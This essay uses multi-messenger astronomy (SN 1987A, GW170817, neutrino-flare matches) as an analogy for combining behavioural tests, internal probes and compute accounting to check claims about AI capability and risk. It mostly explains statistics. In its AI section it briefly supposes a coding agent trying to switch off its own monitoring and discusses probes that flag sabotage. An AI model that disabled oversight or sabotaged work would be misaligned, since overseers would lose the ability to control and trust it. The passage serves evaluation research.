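# Multi-messenger astronomy as a model for cross-checking claims about AI capability

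## What are the channels in astronomy and in AI evaluation?

Multi-messenger astronomy is the study of a cosmic object or event through more than one kind of signal. Astronomers call these signals messengers and count four: light of any wavelength, neutrinos, cosmic rays and gravitational waves. For most of history they had only light. Physicists discovered cosmic rays in 1912, then detected neutrinos from the Sun in the 1960s and their first source of gravitational waves in 2015, according to the timeline in *The Science of the Einstein Telescope* (2025). In *Shaping a Multi-Messenger Universe*, Bonolis, Lalli and La Rana (2025) trace the use of "multi-messenger" in astronomy to around 2000, when large neutrino telescopes were starting up, and report that practitioners still disagree about what the term covers.

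Like astronomers, people who evaluate AI systems have several imperfect ways of measuring something they cannot observe directly. They set a model tasks, examine its internal activity, and estimate how much computation went into it. A channel is one complete way of measuring, from the thing itself through the instrument to the published result. Two neutrino detectors on different continents are therefore two channels, though both observe the same messenger. How much agreement between channels proves depends on how each one works and how it goes wrong. Agreeing results in AI evaluation may therefore not provide the confirmation that astronomers get when neutrinos and light arrive from the same exploding star.

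### The four messengers

Almost everything hot or energetic gives off light. In the most energetic sources, fast electrons produce it by spiralling in magnetic fields or by colliding with weaker light and boosting its energy. Fast protons also produce it when they strike gas or light and create neutral pions, short-lived particles that decay into gamma rays. Light keeps its direction well, and its spectrum shows the source's temperature, composition and speed. But gas and dust absorb it, and *Mapping the multimessenger horizon for γ-ray counterparts of cosmic neutrinos* (2026) explains that energetic gamma rays also collide with background starlight and with the faint microwave glow left over from the Big Bang. These collisions start a cascade of weaker gamma rays, which magnetic fields delay and scatter. According to *Cherenkov Neutrino Telescopes* (2026), a gamma ray at a petaelectronvolt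 (a million billion electronvolts) travels only about 10 kiloparsecs before the losses become severe. That is some 33,000 light-years, less than the width of the Milky Way. Radio dishes, optical telescopes and gamma-ray satellites each record a different part of the spectrum.

Neutrinos are nearly massless particles with no electric charge. They come from nuclear reactions, collapsing stars, and proton collisions that also produce gamma rays. Rodrigues (2026), in *Neutrinos from extreme astrophysical sources*, estimates that each neutrino carries about 5 percent of the parent proton's energy and each gamma ray about 10 percent. The neutrinos leave the source unhindered, but the gamma rays may not. In the nearby galaxy NGC 1068, the neutrino signal is at least ten times as strong as the gamma-ray signal, which Rodrigues attributes to dense X-rays around the central black hole destroying the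 gamma rays.

Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, which lets them escape their sources but also makes them hard to detect. IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole, uses a cubic kilometre of glacial ice with more than 5,000 light sensors frozen into it. Occasionally a neutrino hits an atomic nucleus and produces a charged particle, which gives off a flash of blue light, called Cherenkov light, as it crosses the ice. Physicists use the pattern of light across the sensors to reconstruct the neutrino's energy and direction. The direction is accurate to within a degree for the best events and within about ten degrees for others. At lower energies, particles from collisions in the Earth's atmosphere far outnumber the cosmic ones. In its first decade IceCube recorded only about 300 events promising enough for an alert.

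The physicist Francis Halzen won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. He sketched the idea in a 1988 paper with John Learned (Fattaruso, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2026). The Russian physicist Moisey Markov had earlier proposed using natural bodies of water or ice. The detector was finished in 2011 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026*, 2026), and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space followed in 2013. IceCube (2026) has since reported evidence for two galaxies as sources, and neutrinos from the Milky Way. The origin of most of the neutrinos remains unknown, and IceCube's spokesperson, Erin O'Sullivan, described the task ahead as moving "from the first discoveries to robust detections".

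Cosmic rays are protons and heavier atomic nuclei that natural accelerators have brought to enormous speeds. The most energetic carry as much energy in one particle as a fast-thrown baseball, according to IceCube's page on *Evidence for neutrino emission from X-ray-emitting galaxies*. Cosmic rays deliver matter from their source, but they are electrically charged, so magnetic fields bend their paths and their arrival direction does not point back to it. After six decades of observing the most energetic ones, physicists still do not know what produces them. Detectors spread over the ground record the shower of secondary particles that a cosmic ray sets off in the air. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina works this way, and *Highlights from the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2023) describes using the same array to search for energetic photons and neutrinos, so different messengers can share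 an instrument.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space produced by accelerating massive bodies, most strongly when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. They pass through matter almost unchanged, so material around the source doesn't hide it, and their shape preserves information about the masses and their orbit. The waves are so weak that detectors must measure changes in length far smaller than a proton. The LIGO detectors in the United States and Virgo in Italy do this by using lasers to compare the lengths of two arms, each kilometres long. A single detector gives little information about where a wave came from. The first signal, which the LIGO and Virgo collaborations announced in February 2016, came from two merging black holes. In 2017 astronomers matched another signal, GW170817, with light from the same source.

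### Supernova 1987A

On 23 February 1987, neutrinos and then light reached the Earth from an exploding star in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light-years away. Fiorillo, Raffelt and Vitagliano (2022), in *Strong Supernova 1987A Constraints on Bosons Decaying to Neutrinos*, put the neutrino burst at 7:35 Universal Time and the earliest photographic trace of brightening at 10:38, three hours later. The neutrinos arrived first because they left the core as it collapsed, while the visible outburst began only when the explosion reached the star's outer layers.

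Three underground detectors recorded the burst. *Do SN 1987A data yield the three neutrino masses?* (2025) lists 12 events at Kamiokande-II in Japan, 8 at IMB in the United States and 5 at Baksan in the Soviet Union. Even these small numbers vary between analyses. *SN1987A and neutrino non-radiative decay* (2023) counts 11 at Kamiokande-II, and *Old Data, New Forensics* (2023) omits Baksan because the detector was small and had a large background.

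The three bursts probably coincided, but their timing was less precise than the usual account suggests. IMB's clock was accurate to within 50 milliseconds. Kamiokande-II's clock had an official uncertainty of one minute, and a power cut prevented its operators from recalibrating it afterwards. Baksan's burst appeared 30 seconds after IMB's, but its clock had drifted by 54 seconds over the surrounding weeks. The detection in Japan also involved some luck. The neutrinos arrived at 4:35 on a holiday afternoon, and on a working day the staff would have been changing the data tape at about 4:30.

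A fourth detector, the Liquid Scintillation Detector under Mont Blanc, recorded five events in seven seconds, almost five hours before the others recorded their bursts. Its team was the first to announce a possible detection. The other detectors registered nothing unusual at that time, and the Mont Blanc detector registered nothing unusual during their bursts. Physicists now treat the early cluster as a fluctuation or leave it unexplained, partly because the star would have had to release about 3 × 10^54 ergs to produce it. That is roughly eight to fifteen times the energy in the two supernova models that Fiorillo and colleagues used. The accepted account of 1987A therefore rests on a judgement about which detector to set aside, as well as on agreement between detectors.

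Nobody had planned these observations as a joint campaign, and the gravitational-wave antennas of the day were not recording. SN 1987A was the first object beyond our galaxy that astronomers observed with two messengers, and it is still the only stellar collapse from which anyone has measured neutrinos (Fiorillo, Heinlein and colleagues, 2023, *Supernova Simulations Confront SN 1987A Neutrinos*). The evidence that its core collapsed is much stronger than the evidence about how it cooled. The paper's modern simulations fit the first seconds of the neutrino signal well, but their newborn neutron stars cool within 5 to 9 seconds, too soon to explain the last events at Kamiokande-II and Baksan.

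### False alarms and likelihood ratios

The false-alarm rate of a channel is how often it reports a signal when there is none. *Bayesian analysis of neutrinos observed from supernova SN 1987A* gives a rate of 0.187 background events per second for the Kamiokande-II detector. That is an average of 2.4 events in 13 seconds, which is long enough to hold the whole 1987 burst. If background events arrive at random, about one 13-second stretch in 100,000 will contain twelve or more. A day has some 6,600 such stretches, so counting events alone would produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

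The likelihood ratio compares two explanations. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. (Statisticians call it a Bayes factor when they compare two models.) Suppose a detector records *n* events in a period when background should supply *b* and a supernova would add *s*. For random arrivals the ratio is

((*s* + *b*) / *b*)^*n* × e^(−*s*).

How strongly twelve events at Kamiokande-II favour a supernova over background depends on exactly what the claim predicts. The cooler of the two models from 2022 predicts 9.12 supernova events, which makes the ratio about 14,000 to 1 in favour of a supernova. The hotter model predicts 21.3, which makes it only about 400 to 1.

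A likelihood ratio of 14,000 to 1 is not conclusive here, because nearby supernovae are rare. If one occurs every fifty years, the odds against finding it in any particular 13-second stretch are about 120 million to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio still leaves odds of about 8,000 to 1 against, so the count at one detector should not have convinced anybody by itself. The rest of the case came from the energies of the events (background at the energy of the first one was about 1,800 times rarer than at the energy of the third), from the other detectors, and from the star visibly exploding. IceCube's team makes a related calculation for its own alerts. NASA explains that the team sorts them into Gold and Bronze streams by comparing the number of real cosmic events expected at a given energy with the number of background events.

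### Three channels for AI

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a given kind of task. A hypothetical example is that a certain language model, with ordinary software tools and a day to work, can find an unknown security flaw in a popular web server and write a working attack. A risk claim is a statement about how likely a system is to cause a given harm or behave in a given unsafe way. An example is that the same model, working as a coding agent inside a company, will try to switch off its own monitoring in fewer than one job in 10,000. Having a capability does not imply a high risk, because a model may be able to disable its monitoring but almost never try.

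A behavioural test measures what a model outputs or does on set tasks. To test the capability claim, evaluators can give the model a server with a flaw they know about and check whether its attack works. To test the risk claim, they can run simulated jobs and count the attempts. Even if no attempt occurs, they need about 30,000 independent runs to put the rate below one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, and the simulated jobs must resemble the real ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should specify about the system under test, including its version, its tools and its budget for each task. Wider conclusions need more argument, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues against claims of general reasoning ability that rest on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam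 questions.

An internal probe measures a model's internal activity, usually with a small classifier. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the numbers passing through its layers, and train the classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. The labels might separate flawed code from sound code for the capability claim, or attempts at sabotage from ordinary work for the risk claim. A successful probe establishes that the model's internal activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats that possibility as one of two main alternatives that researchers must rule out. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably would not convince many people that the model is dangerous.

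Compute accounting means estimating the arithmetic used to train or run a model, and inferring from it what the model should be able to do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations. Evaluators can then check what earlier models with similar totals could do, including whether any of them found flaws in servers. This comparison relies on behavioural tests of the earlier models, so some of the errors in those tests carry over into compute accounting. Compute accounting has much less bearing on the risk claim, because evaluators cannot infer from the amount of arithmetic what a model tends to do with its abilities.

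False-alarm rates and likelihood ratios have the same definitions in AI evaluation as in astronomy. A behavioural test raises a false alarm when a model passes only because the answers were in its training data, and a probe raises one when it flags ordinary work as sabotage. To estimate either rate, evaluators need many runs on systems that they have good reason to think lack the capability or the bad behaviour. These runs would serve the same purpose as Kamiokande-II's long quiet periods.

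Nobody appears to have published a comparison between multi-messenger astronomy and these three channels, so the comparison remains an untested analogy rather than an established method. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on pharmaceuticals, genome editing and nanoscience, and says that no analogy fits AI perfectly. Papers on both AI and multi-messenger astronomy usually treat AI as a tool for astronomers. For example, *An agentic framework for gravitational-wave counterpart association in the multi-messenger era* (2026) presents a language-model agent that matches gravitational waves with light by time and position. Research on what language models know about grammar is closer in method to multi-messenger astronomy. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) treats probes and behavioural tests as converging evidence that models learn real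 linguistic structure, but not yet as conclusive evidence, because each method has its own known faults.

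## How do astronomers decide that two signals come from one source?

On 17 August 2017, a gravitational wave and a burst of gamma rays reached the Earth within two seconds of each other. Since the 1980s, theorists had suspected that colliding neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) cause the shorter kind of gamma-ray burst, but the evidence was indirect. A shared source would confirm the idea. But the signals could also have arrived together by chance, because the Fermi satellite records a short gamma-ray burst about once every eight days. To decide between the two, astronomers had to extend false-alarm rates and likelihood ratios from one detector to a pair.

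### The wave and the burst

Astronomers call the wave GW170817 and the burst GRB 170817A. Software first found the wave in data from one LIGO detector, at Hanford in Washington State, and automatically matched it with a notice from Fermi. Further analysis found the same signal in data from LIGO's second detector, in Louisiana. It was the loudest gravitational-wave signal detected until then, according to the discovery paper, *GW170817* (2017).

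Each detection was convincing on its own. *Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (LIGO, Virgo, Fermi and INTEGRAL teams, 2017) reports that noise would imitate a gravitational wave this strong less than once in 80,000 years. Analysts estimate this rate by shifting the detectors' data in time. Fermi's onboard software had detected the burst without prompting from the ground. The gamma rays began 1.74 ± 0.05 seconds after the merger.

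The positions were much less precise than the times. LIGO and Virgo together narrowed the source of the wave, with 90 percent probability, to 28 square degrees of sky, about 140 times the area of the full Moon. At the same probability, Fermi placed the burst within about 1,100 square degrees. The LIGO-Virgo region lay entirely inside Fermi's.

### The chance of an accident

The teams began by assuming that the two events had nothing to do with each other. They then calculated how often an unrelated short burst would arrive within 1.74 seconds of the wave, before or after it. Fermi's burst monitor had recorded 351 short bursts in 3,324 days, but it switches off for 15 percent of the time while the satellite crosses a zone of intense radiation over the South Atlantic. The chance is therefore

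2 × 1.74 seconds × 351 / (0.85 × 3,324 days) = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 200,000. Statisticians call this a p-value: the probability of a match at least this good if there is no real connection.

The calculation counts only short bursts, which by convention last less than two seconds. GRB 170817A lasted 2.0 seconds, give or take half a second, and based on Fermi's data alone, it was only three times more likely to be a short burst than a long one. Long bursts are several times more common, so including them would raise the chance of a coincidence severalfold but still leave it very small.

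To compare the positions, the teams divided the sky into small patches. For each patch, they multiplied the probability that the wave came from there by the probability that the burst did, then added up the products. A high total means the two maps agree. To see how high the total could get by chance, they took Fermi's maps of 164 short bursts, shifted and rotated each one at random ten times, and recalculated the total each time. About one in a hundred of these scrambled maps agreed with the wave's position as well as the real one did, which gives a p-value of 0.01.

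Multiplying the two p-values gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. Physicists call this 5.3 sigma, because a random value from a bell curve lands at least 5.3 standard deviations above the average about that rarely. Multiplying is valid only if, among accidental matches, a close match in time doesn't make a close match in position more likely. That seems safe to assume here, because the direction of an unrelated burst shouldn't depend on when it arrives.

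The product is the probability that unrelated signals would match at least this closely in both time and position. It is somewhat too small to serve as the overall p-value, because other outcomes, such as a closer match in time with a poorer one in position, would have looked equally impressive. Fisher's method, a standard correction for this, gives about 9 × 10⁻⁷, or 4.8 sigma. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but it would matter in a borderline case.

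### The odds of a common source

A p-value describes only what happens if the signals are unrelated. Ashton, Burns and colleagues (2017), in *Coincident Detection Significance in Multimessenger Astronomy*, compared that possibility directly with a common source. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the two sets of data, and let *θ* stand for everything the signals would share if they had one source, such as its position and the time of the merger. Nobody knows *θ* exactly, so the probability of the data under a common source is an average over its possible values:

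*P*(*D*₁, *D*₂ | one source) = ∫ *P*(*D*₁ | *θ*) *P*(*D*₂ | *θ*) *P*(*θ*) d*θ*.

Bayes' theorem allows each *P*(*D* | *θ*) to be rewritten as *P*(*D*) *P*(*θ* | *D*) / *P*(*θ*). If the sources are unrelated, the probability of the data is simply *P*(*D*₁) × *P*(*D*₂). Dividing the first probability by the second cancels those terms and leaves the likelihood ratio, which Ashton and colleagues call the overlap integral:

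*I* = ∫ *P*(*θ* | *D*₁) *P*(*θ* | *D*₂) / *P*(*θ*) d*θ*.

The integral is large when both data sets favour the same values of *θ* and those values were unlikely beforehand. The first line of the derivation multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes that, once *θ* is fixed, an error in one data set carries no information about an error in the other. If a common fault pushed both position estimates towards the same wrong part of the sky, the overlap would be just as large and the formula would overstate the evidence.

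Position alone gives a simple version. Suppose that each instrument marks out an area of sky, A or B, and treats every point inside it as equally likely. The integral becomes

*I* = whole sky × shared area / (area A × area B).

The whole sky covers about 41,253 square degrees, and the shared area is the full 28 square degrees of the gravitational-wave region. The result is 41,253 × 28 / (28 × 1,100), or about 37.5. Ashton and colleagues used the full probability maps instead of flat areas and obtained 32.4. They also found that areas drawn at other confidence levels could make the simple estimate too high or too low by a factor of a few, so the close match is partly luck.

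The 28 square degrees cancel out of the calculation. If LIGO and Virgo had located the wave's source to a single square degree inside Fermi's region, the factor would still have been 37.5, because Fermi's imprecision limits it. If an instrument could not locate the burst at all, its region would be the whole sky and the factor would be 1, so its agreement with any other instrument on position would be no evidence that the signals shared a source. If only half of the gravitational-wave region had fallen inside Fermi's, the factor would have been about 19.

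Timing adds much more to the odds. Theory suggests that the gamma rays should arrive between one second before the merger and five seconds after it, a window of six seconds. Searches for such pairs had used the same window years earlier, so nobody had tailored it to this event. Fermi detects 0.124 short bursts a day, or one every 697,000 seconds on average. If every merger that LIGO can detect also produces a burst that Fermi can detect, the time factor is 697,000 / 6, or about 116,000. Multiplying by 32.4 gives odds of about 3.8 million to one in favour of a common source. Because the rates are uncertain, Ashton and colleagues report the odds as above a million to one.

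These are odds and not just a likelihood ratio, because the burst rate already accounts for how common the competing explanation is. The full expression is

odds = *R*_both / (*R*_wave × *R*_burst × window) × *I*,

where *R*_both is the rate of events that both instruments should detect, and the other two are the rates for events that only one of them detects. Setting *R*_both equal to *R*_wave gives the figure of 3.8 million. That was generous. In *A Joint Ranking Statistic for Multi-messenger Astronomical Searches with Gravitational Waves*, Piotrzkowski, Baylor and Magaña Hernandez (2021) used an expected 0.14 joint detections a year against 0.8 neutron-star mergers, and the odds fell to about 870,000 to one.

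Piotrzkowski and colleagues then added more shared properties. Including the distance of the source and a catalogue of galaxies raised the odds to 6.5 million. Adding the tilt of the orbit, the duration of the burst and a more detailed analysis of the wave raised them to 320 million. The larger number is less reliable than its size suggests. They acknowledge that their model of how a burst's brightness varies with viewing angle came partly from this same event, which makes the argument somewhat circular. The distance and tilt terms also improved the score of a far more doubtful pairing by similar factors, so they may do little to separate real matches from accidental ones.

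### How a p-value differs from odds

The p-value of 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ means that if the signals were unrelated, there would be one chance in 20 million of such a good match. To calculate the probability that they were in fact unrelated, which is a different quantity, astronomers also need to know how well a common source would explain the data and how often such sources occur.

If only one neutron-star merger in a million produced a burst that Fermi could detect, the odds in favor of a common source would fall from 3.8 million to one to about 4 to one. The p-value would stay the same, because its calculation doesn't involve the possibility of a common source. The odds also depend on the time window. Some unusual theories allow the gamma rays to arrive anywhere from 100 seconds before the merger to 1,000 seconds after it. A window that wide would cut the original odds to about 20,000 to one, although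 the signals were only 1.74 seconds apart.

P-values are useful when a team must decide within minutes whether to send out an alert, because a rule that accepts every match below a certain p-value has a known rate of false alarms. The odds are better suited to judging a single event afterwards, provided that people state the assumptions behind them.

Both calculations so far assume that each signal is real. A second messenger can also help when one signal might be noise. In *Enhancing the significance of astrophysical events with multimessenger coincidences*, Veske, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated how a neutrino should change the probability that a weak gravitational-wave candidate is genuine. They multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio for the neutrino data, as with the 1987 supernova. In their examples, a very energetic neutrino at the right time and place could raise the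 probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9, which requires a likelihood ratio of 81. The size of the increase depends on how many neutrinos the merger should emit, which theorists do not know well. If a model predicts no detectable neutrinos, a coincident one leaves the probability unchanged.

### The optical flash

Almost eleven hours after the merger, astronomers using the Swope telescope in Chile found a new point of light beside the galaxy NGC 4993, about 130 million light-years away. They first called it SSS17a and later AT 2017gfo. It looked like a kilonova, the glow of newly made radioactive elements that a neutron-star merger throws into space. Several other teams found it independently within an hour, according to *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017). Observers detected X-rays from the same spot about 9 days after the merger and radio waves about 16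 days after it.

The position of the flash matched that of the gravitational wave, but this was almost no evidence that they shared a source. The Swope team had carried out a directed search, looking only where another channel had already indicated a source. *Swope Supernova Survey 2017a (SSS17a), the Optical Counterpart* (2017) shows the galaxies they observed, all chosen from a catalogue as possible hosts of the gravitational-wave source. Elder (2024) points out in *Independent Evidence in Multi-messenger Astrophysics* that anything they found was "all but guaranteed" to agree with the wave's position.

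The overlap formula must use the searched region here instead of the whole sky, because the telescope could not have found a flash anywhere else. A point of light inside the region of 28 square degrees therefore earns a factor of 1, whereas using the whole sky would give 41,253 / 28, or nearly 1,500. The other teams' sightings show that the flash was real and not a fault in one camera, but they don't strengthen its link with the wave, because those teams were searching the same region for the same reason. The same limit would apply to an AI evaluator who examined a model's internal activity only on tasks where its answers had already looked suspicious.

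A better question is how often a similar search of a random patch of sky would find a similar flash. Nobody has done this, so Siebert, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Unprecedented Properties of the First Electromagnetic Counterpart*, estimated the answer from how rare such flashes are. AT 2017gfo faded by more than five magnitudes in blue-green light within a week, a factor of over 100 in brightness. No other known event of similar luminosity had faded by more than one magnitude in that time. AT 2017gfo also cooled from about 10,000 to 2,500 kelvin in about a week.

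Their estimate has three parts:

- **How common such flashes are.** Surveys had found 58 supernovae close enough that a flash like AT 2017gfo would also have been visible, but no such flash. If the surveys should have caught 2.3 of them on average, the chance of catching none would be 10 percent, so 2.3 is the upper limit at 90 percent confidence. Siebert and colleagues assumed that surveys miss three out of four, which allows for about nine such flashes, or 0.16 for every supernova.
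- **How often a supernova would occur in the right place.** Within the region and range of distances that the wave indicated, they expected 0.010 supernovae a year, or one a century.
- **How recently the flash had appeared.** An automated survey had photographed the same spot 2.0 days before the discovery and seen nothing.

Multiplying 0.16 by 0.010 a year and by 2.0 days gives a chance of at most 9 × 10⁻⁶ that an unrelated flash of this kind would have appeared there in that time. The two-day limit is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody knows how bright the flash would have been in the earlier picture. With the next most recent picture, taken 21 days before the discovery, the chance rises to at most 1 × 10⁻⁴. Defining a rare class of objects after seeing its first member is also risky, because almost any object is unique if described in enough detail. Much of that concern is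 removed here because kilonova models had predicted the speed of the fading, which set the flash apart by a wide margin. The Swope team also searched 95 percent of the likely region over two weeks and found no other new source that was as plausible a match.

A directed search can still contribute evidence from a weak signal. The detector on INTEGRAL, another gamma-ray satellite, recorded a small excess lasting a tenth of a second. The LIGO, Virgo, Fermi and INTEGRAL teams note that this excess would not have counted as a burst on its own, but that a search around the time of the gravitational wave would have picked it out at 3.2 sigma. That search fixed only the time to look, and noise would seldom have produced such an excess at that time.

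### Convergent and complementary evidence

Astronomers used the messengers from this event as both convergent and complementary evidence. Lines of evidence are convergent if each supports the same conclusion on its own, and complementary if they support a conclusion only when combined. Elder uses the event to distinguish the two because mistakes affect them in opposite ways.

Two separate lines of evidence support the claim that two neutron stars merged. Astronomers calculated from the gravitational wave that the objects had masses between 0.86 and 2.26 times that of the Sun, which is the range for neutron stars. The light is also evidence of neutron stars, because two merging black holes would not have produced a flash like this one, and its colour and fading fitted models of a kilonova. The evidence from the light would hold even if the theory used to calculate the masses were flawed.

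Elder counts lines of evidence as independent when they do not share an assumption that could plausibly be wrong. Independence is a matter of degree, because all the evidence here depends on some common physics. The wave and the light are fairly independent by this standard because different processes produced them and different kinds of instrument recorded them. But their agreement supports only the broad conclusion. The light contains little information about the final orbits of the two stars, so it cannot confirm the detailed models physicists use to interpret gravitational waves, though it does show that those models were not badly wrong.

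The claim that neutron-star mergers cause both short gamma-ray bursts and kilonovae rests on complementary evidence. The gravitational waves identified the merger but could not show what light it gave off, and the gamma-ray burst and kilonova could not by themselves establish that two neutron stars had merged. The conclusion also depends on the arguments that link the three signals, and it fails if any of those arguments fails. If two lines of evidence each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, a conclusion that needs both has an 81 percent chance of being well supported. A conclusion that needs only one of them has a 1 percent chance of losing all its support. If the two lines always went wrong together, having both would make that conclusion no safer than having one.

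The event also let astronomers measure the speed of gravity, which they could not have done with either signal alone. After travelling at least 85 million light-years, the gamma rays arrived only 1.74 seconds after the gravitational wave. If the gamma rays left the source between zero and ten seconds after the wave, the speeds of gravity and light differ by no more than about three parts in 10¹⁵.

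The Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, involves both kinds of evidence. For a nearby galaxy, it is roughly the galaxy's speed away from us divided by its distance. *A gravitational-wave standard siren measurement of the Hubble constant* (2017) takes a distance of 43.8 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years) from the strength of the wave, and a speed of 3,017 kilometres per second from the light of NGC 4993 and its neighbours. The full analysis gives 70.0 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with a range of 62 to 82. This part of the argument is complementary, since it needs the distance, the speed and the right galaxy. The choice of galaxy is fairly secure, because a galaxy as bright as NGC 4993 would lie so close to the flash by chance only 0.004 percent of the time.

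The result could have served as convergent evidence, because astronomers had already measured the constant in other ways. But two of the best earlier measurements disagreed. One, from the faint microwave glow of the early universe, gave 67.7, and the other, from exploding stars, gave 73.2. The new value was consistent with both, so it did not support one over the other. Elder concludes that this hardly counts as convergence. A measurement with such a wide range would have been consistent with almost any plausible value, much as data from a detector that cannot locate a burst are consistent with every position.

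Most of the uncertainty came from the tilt of the orbit, because a distant pair of stars seen face-on produces a wave about as strong as a nearer pair seen edge-on. In *A standard siren measurement of the Hubble constant using GW170817*, Palmese, Kaur and colleagues (2023) reduced this uncertainty with later observations of the afterglow, the fading light from the jet of matter that the merger launched. They obtained 75.5, with an uncertainty of about 7 percent instead of 14. This extra precision depends on assumptions about the jet's shape and behaviour, so the new estimate could be wrong in more ways than the old one.

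### The missing neutrinos

IceCube, the Pierre Auger Observatory and ANTARES, a neutrino telescope in the Mediterranean, looked for neutrinos from the merger. They searched from 500 seconds before the merger to 500 seconds after it, and over the following 14 days, but found none that matched the source (Albert, André and colleagues, 2017, *Search for High-energy Neutrinos from Binary Neutron Star Merger GW170817*).

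When a detector finds nothing, astronomers can still set an upper limit on what the source emitted. As with the surveys that had never seen a similar flash, a search with almost no background and no detections rules out, at 90 percent confidence, any source that should have produced more than 2.3 detections on average. A source must be brighter to produce that many detections in a less sensitive detector, so the limit is weaker.

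Sensitivity depended heavily on where the source was in the sky. IceCube and ANTARES work best when neutrinos come up through the Earth, which blocks the other particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. At the time of the merger, the source was above the horizon for both detectors. They would have been about ten times more sensitive if it had been near or below the horizon. The source was better placed for Auger, which is most sensitive to neutrinos that skim through the Earth's crust, because it was just below Auger's horizon for the whole 1,000 seconds.

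Over the next 14 days, the Earth's rotation kept the source outside Auger's best field of view about 96 percent of the time. Auger again found nothing, but its upper limit for that period was about 32 times weaker. IceCube, at the South Pole, had the source in constant view, and its limit weakened by only about a fifth.

The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows how much such a result should count against a theory. With no detections, the ratio reduces to e^(−*s*), where *s* is the number of detections the theory predicts. Relative to a theory that predicted none, a theory that predicted three would become about 20 times less likely, while one that predicted 0.01 would become only about 1 percent less likely.

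Most theories of this merger were closer to the second case. The burst was between a hundred and a million times less energetic than other short bursts at known distances, probably because its jet pointed at least 20 degrees away from the Earth. If so, few neutrinos would have come toward the Earth. Albert and colleagues could constrain only an optimistic model in which the jet pointed straight at the Earth and kept producing neutrinos after the first flash. They calculated that the observatories would probably have detected no neutrinos from the first flash alone, even if the jet had pointed straight at them.

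## Which astronomical coincidences turned out weaker than they looked?

Few later coincidences have been as convincing as GW170817. *AT2025ulz and S250818k* (Hall, Palmese and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight years after it, astronomers still had not confidently matched light with a second gravitational wave. Astronomers have proposed sources for dozens of high-energy neutrinos, but many of those proposals depend on a single neutrino whose direction fits the source. Several well-known matches have since weakened or failed, for different reasons.

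### Three neutrinos and three flares

A tidal disruption event occurs when a star passes so close to a supermassive black hole that tidal forces tear it apart. Roughly half of the star's material ends up in a disc around the black hole, and the event shines for months or years. Shocks or jets in the debris might accelerate protons and so produce neutrinos.

On 1 October 2019, IceCube sent out an alert for a neutrino of about 200 trillion electronvolts. It put the probability that the neutrino came from space rather than the Earth's atmosphere at 59 percent. Seven hours later the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope survey in California, began observing the part of the sky the neutrino had come from. It identified AT2019dsg, a tidal disruption event that had peaked about 150 days earlier, as a possible source.

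Spiering (2026), in *Neutrino Astronomy at High Energies*, gives the original estimates of the chance that the match was accidental. Fewer than two tidal disruption events with radio emission are usually visible in the whole northern sky, so the chance of finding one near such a neutrino was below 0.5 percent. AT2019dsg was also the second brightest of the 17 tidal disruption events the survey had detected, and the chance of a match with one at least that bright was 0.2 percent.

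A second neutrino, in May 2020, matched an exceptionally bright flare, AT2019fdr. The probability of two matches with such bright events occurring by chance was 0.034 percent. Both flares had strong dust echoes, which are delayed infrared glows from dust heated by the flare. *Multi-messenger Observations of Tidal Disruption Events*, a 2023 review, describes how this led to a search for other flares with dust echoes near neutrino alerts, which found a third match, AT2019aalc. Astronomers had earlier dismissed it as ordinary activity in a galaxy's nucleus. The joint significance of the three matches was 3.6 sigma according to Rodrigues, or 3.7 according to the 2023 review. At 3.6 sigma, the probability of such a result occurring by chance is about one in 6,000. But the first two matches had suggested looking for dust echoes, so only the third was a fresh test of that idea.

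The case seemed to grow stronger with further study. All three flares had X-ray and radio properties that are rare among tidal disruption events, and theorists proposed several reasons why the neutrinos might arrive months after the light. Gamma-ray telescopes also observed the region around AT2019dsg. FACT began observing 53 seconds after the alert, but *Prompt Searches for Very-High-Energy γ-Ray Counterparts to IceCube Astrophysical Neutrino Alerts* (2025) reports only an upper limit from its data. None of this work tested whether the neutrinos had come from the direction of the flares.

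The same algorithm, Millipede, estimated all three directions. Each alert came from a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which left a track of light through the ice. Millipede treated the track as a chain of small particle showers. For each point on a grid covering the sky, it calculated how well the recorded light fit a muon from that direction. The alert region consisted of every point where the fit was not much worse than the best one.

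A standard theorem gives the acceptable difference in the ideal case. If *L* is the likelihood of the data for a given direction, the quantity

2 × (ln *L*(best direction) − ln *L*(true direction))

should be below 1.4 half of the time and below 4.6 in 90 percent of cases. Sommani and Yuan (2025), in *Improvements in the Reconstruction of IceCube Realtime Alerts*, explain that Millipede did not behave this way. Regions drawn with those limits were often tiny and missed the true direction too often. IceCube had therefore simulated a single event repeatedly, derived limits of 22.2 and 64.2 from it, and applied them to every alert. This made most regions much larger. But different events needed different limits, so a region labelled 90 percent did not reliably have a 90 percent chance of containing the source.

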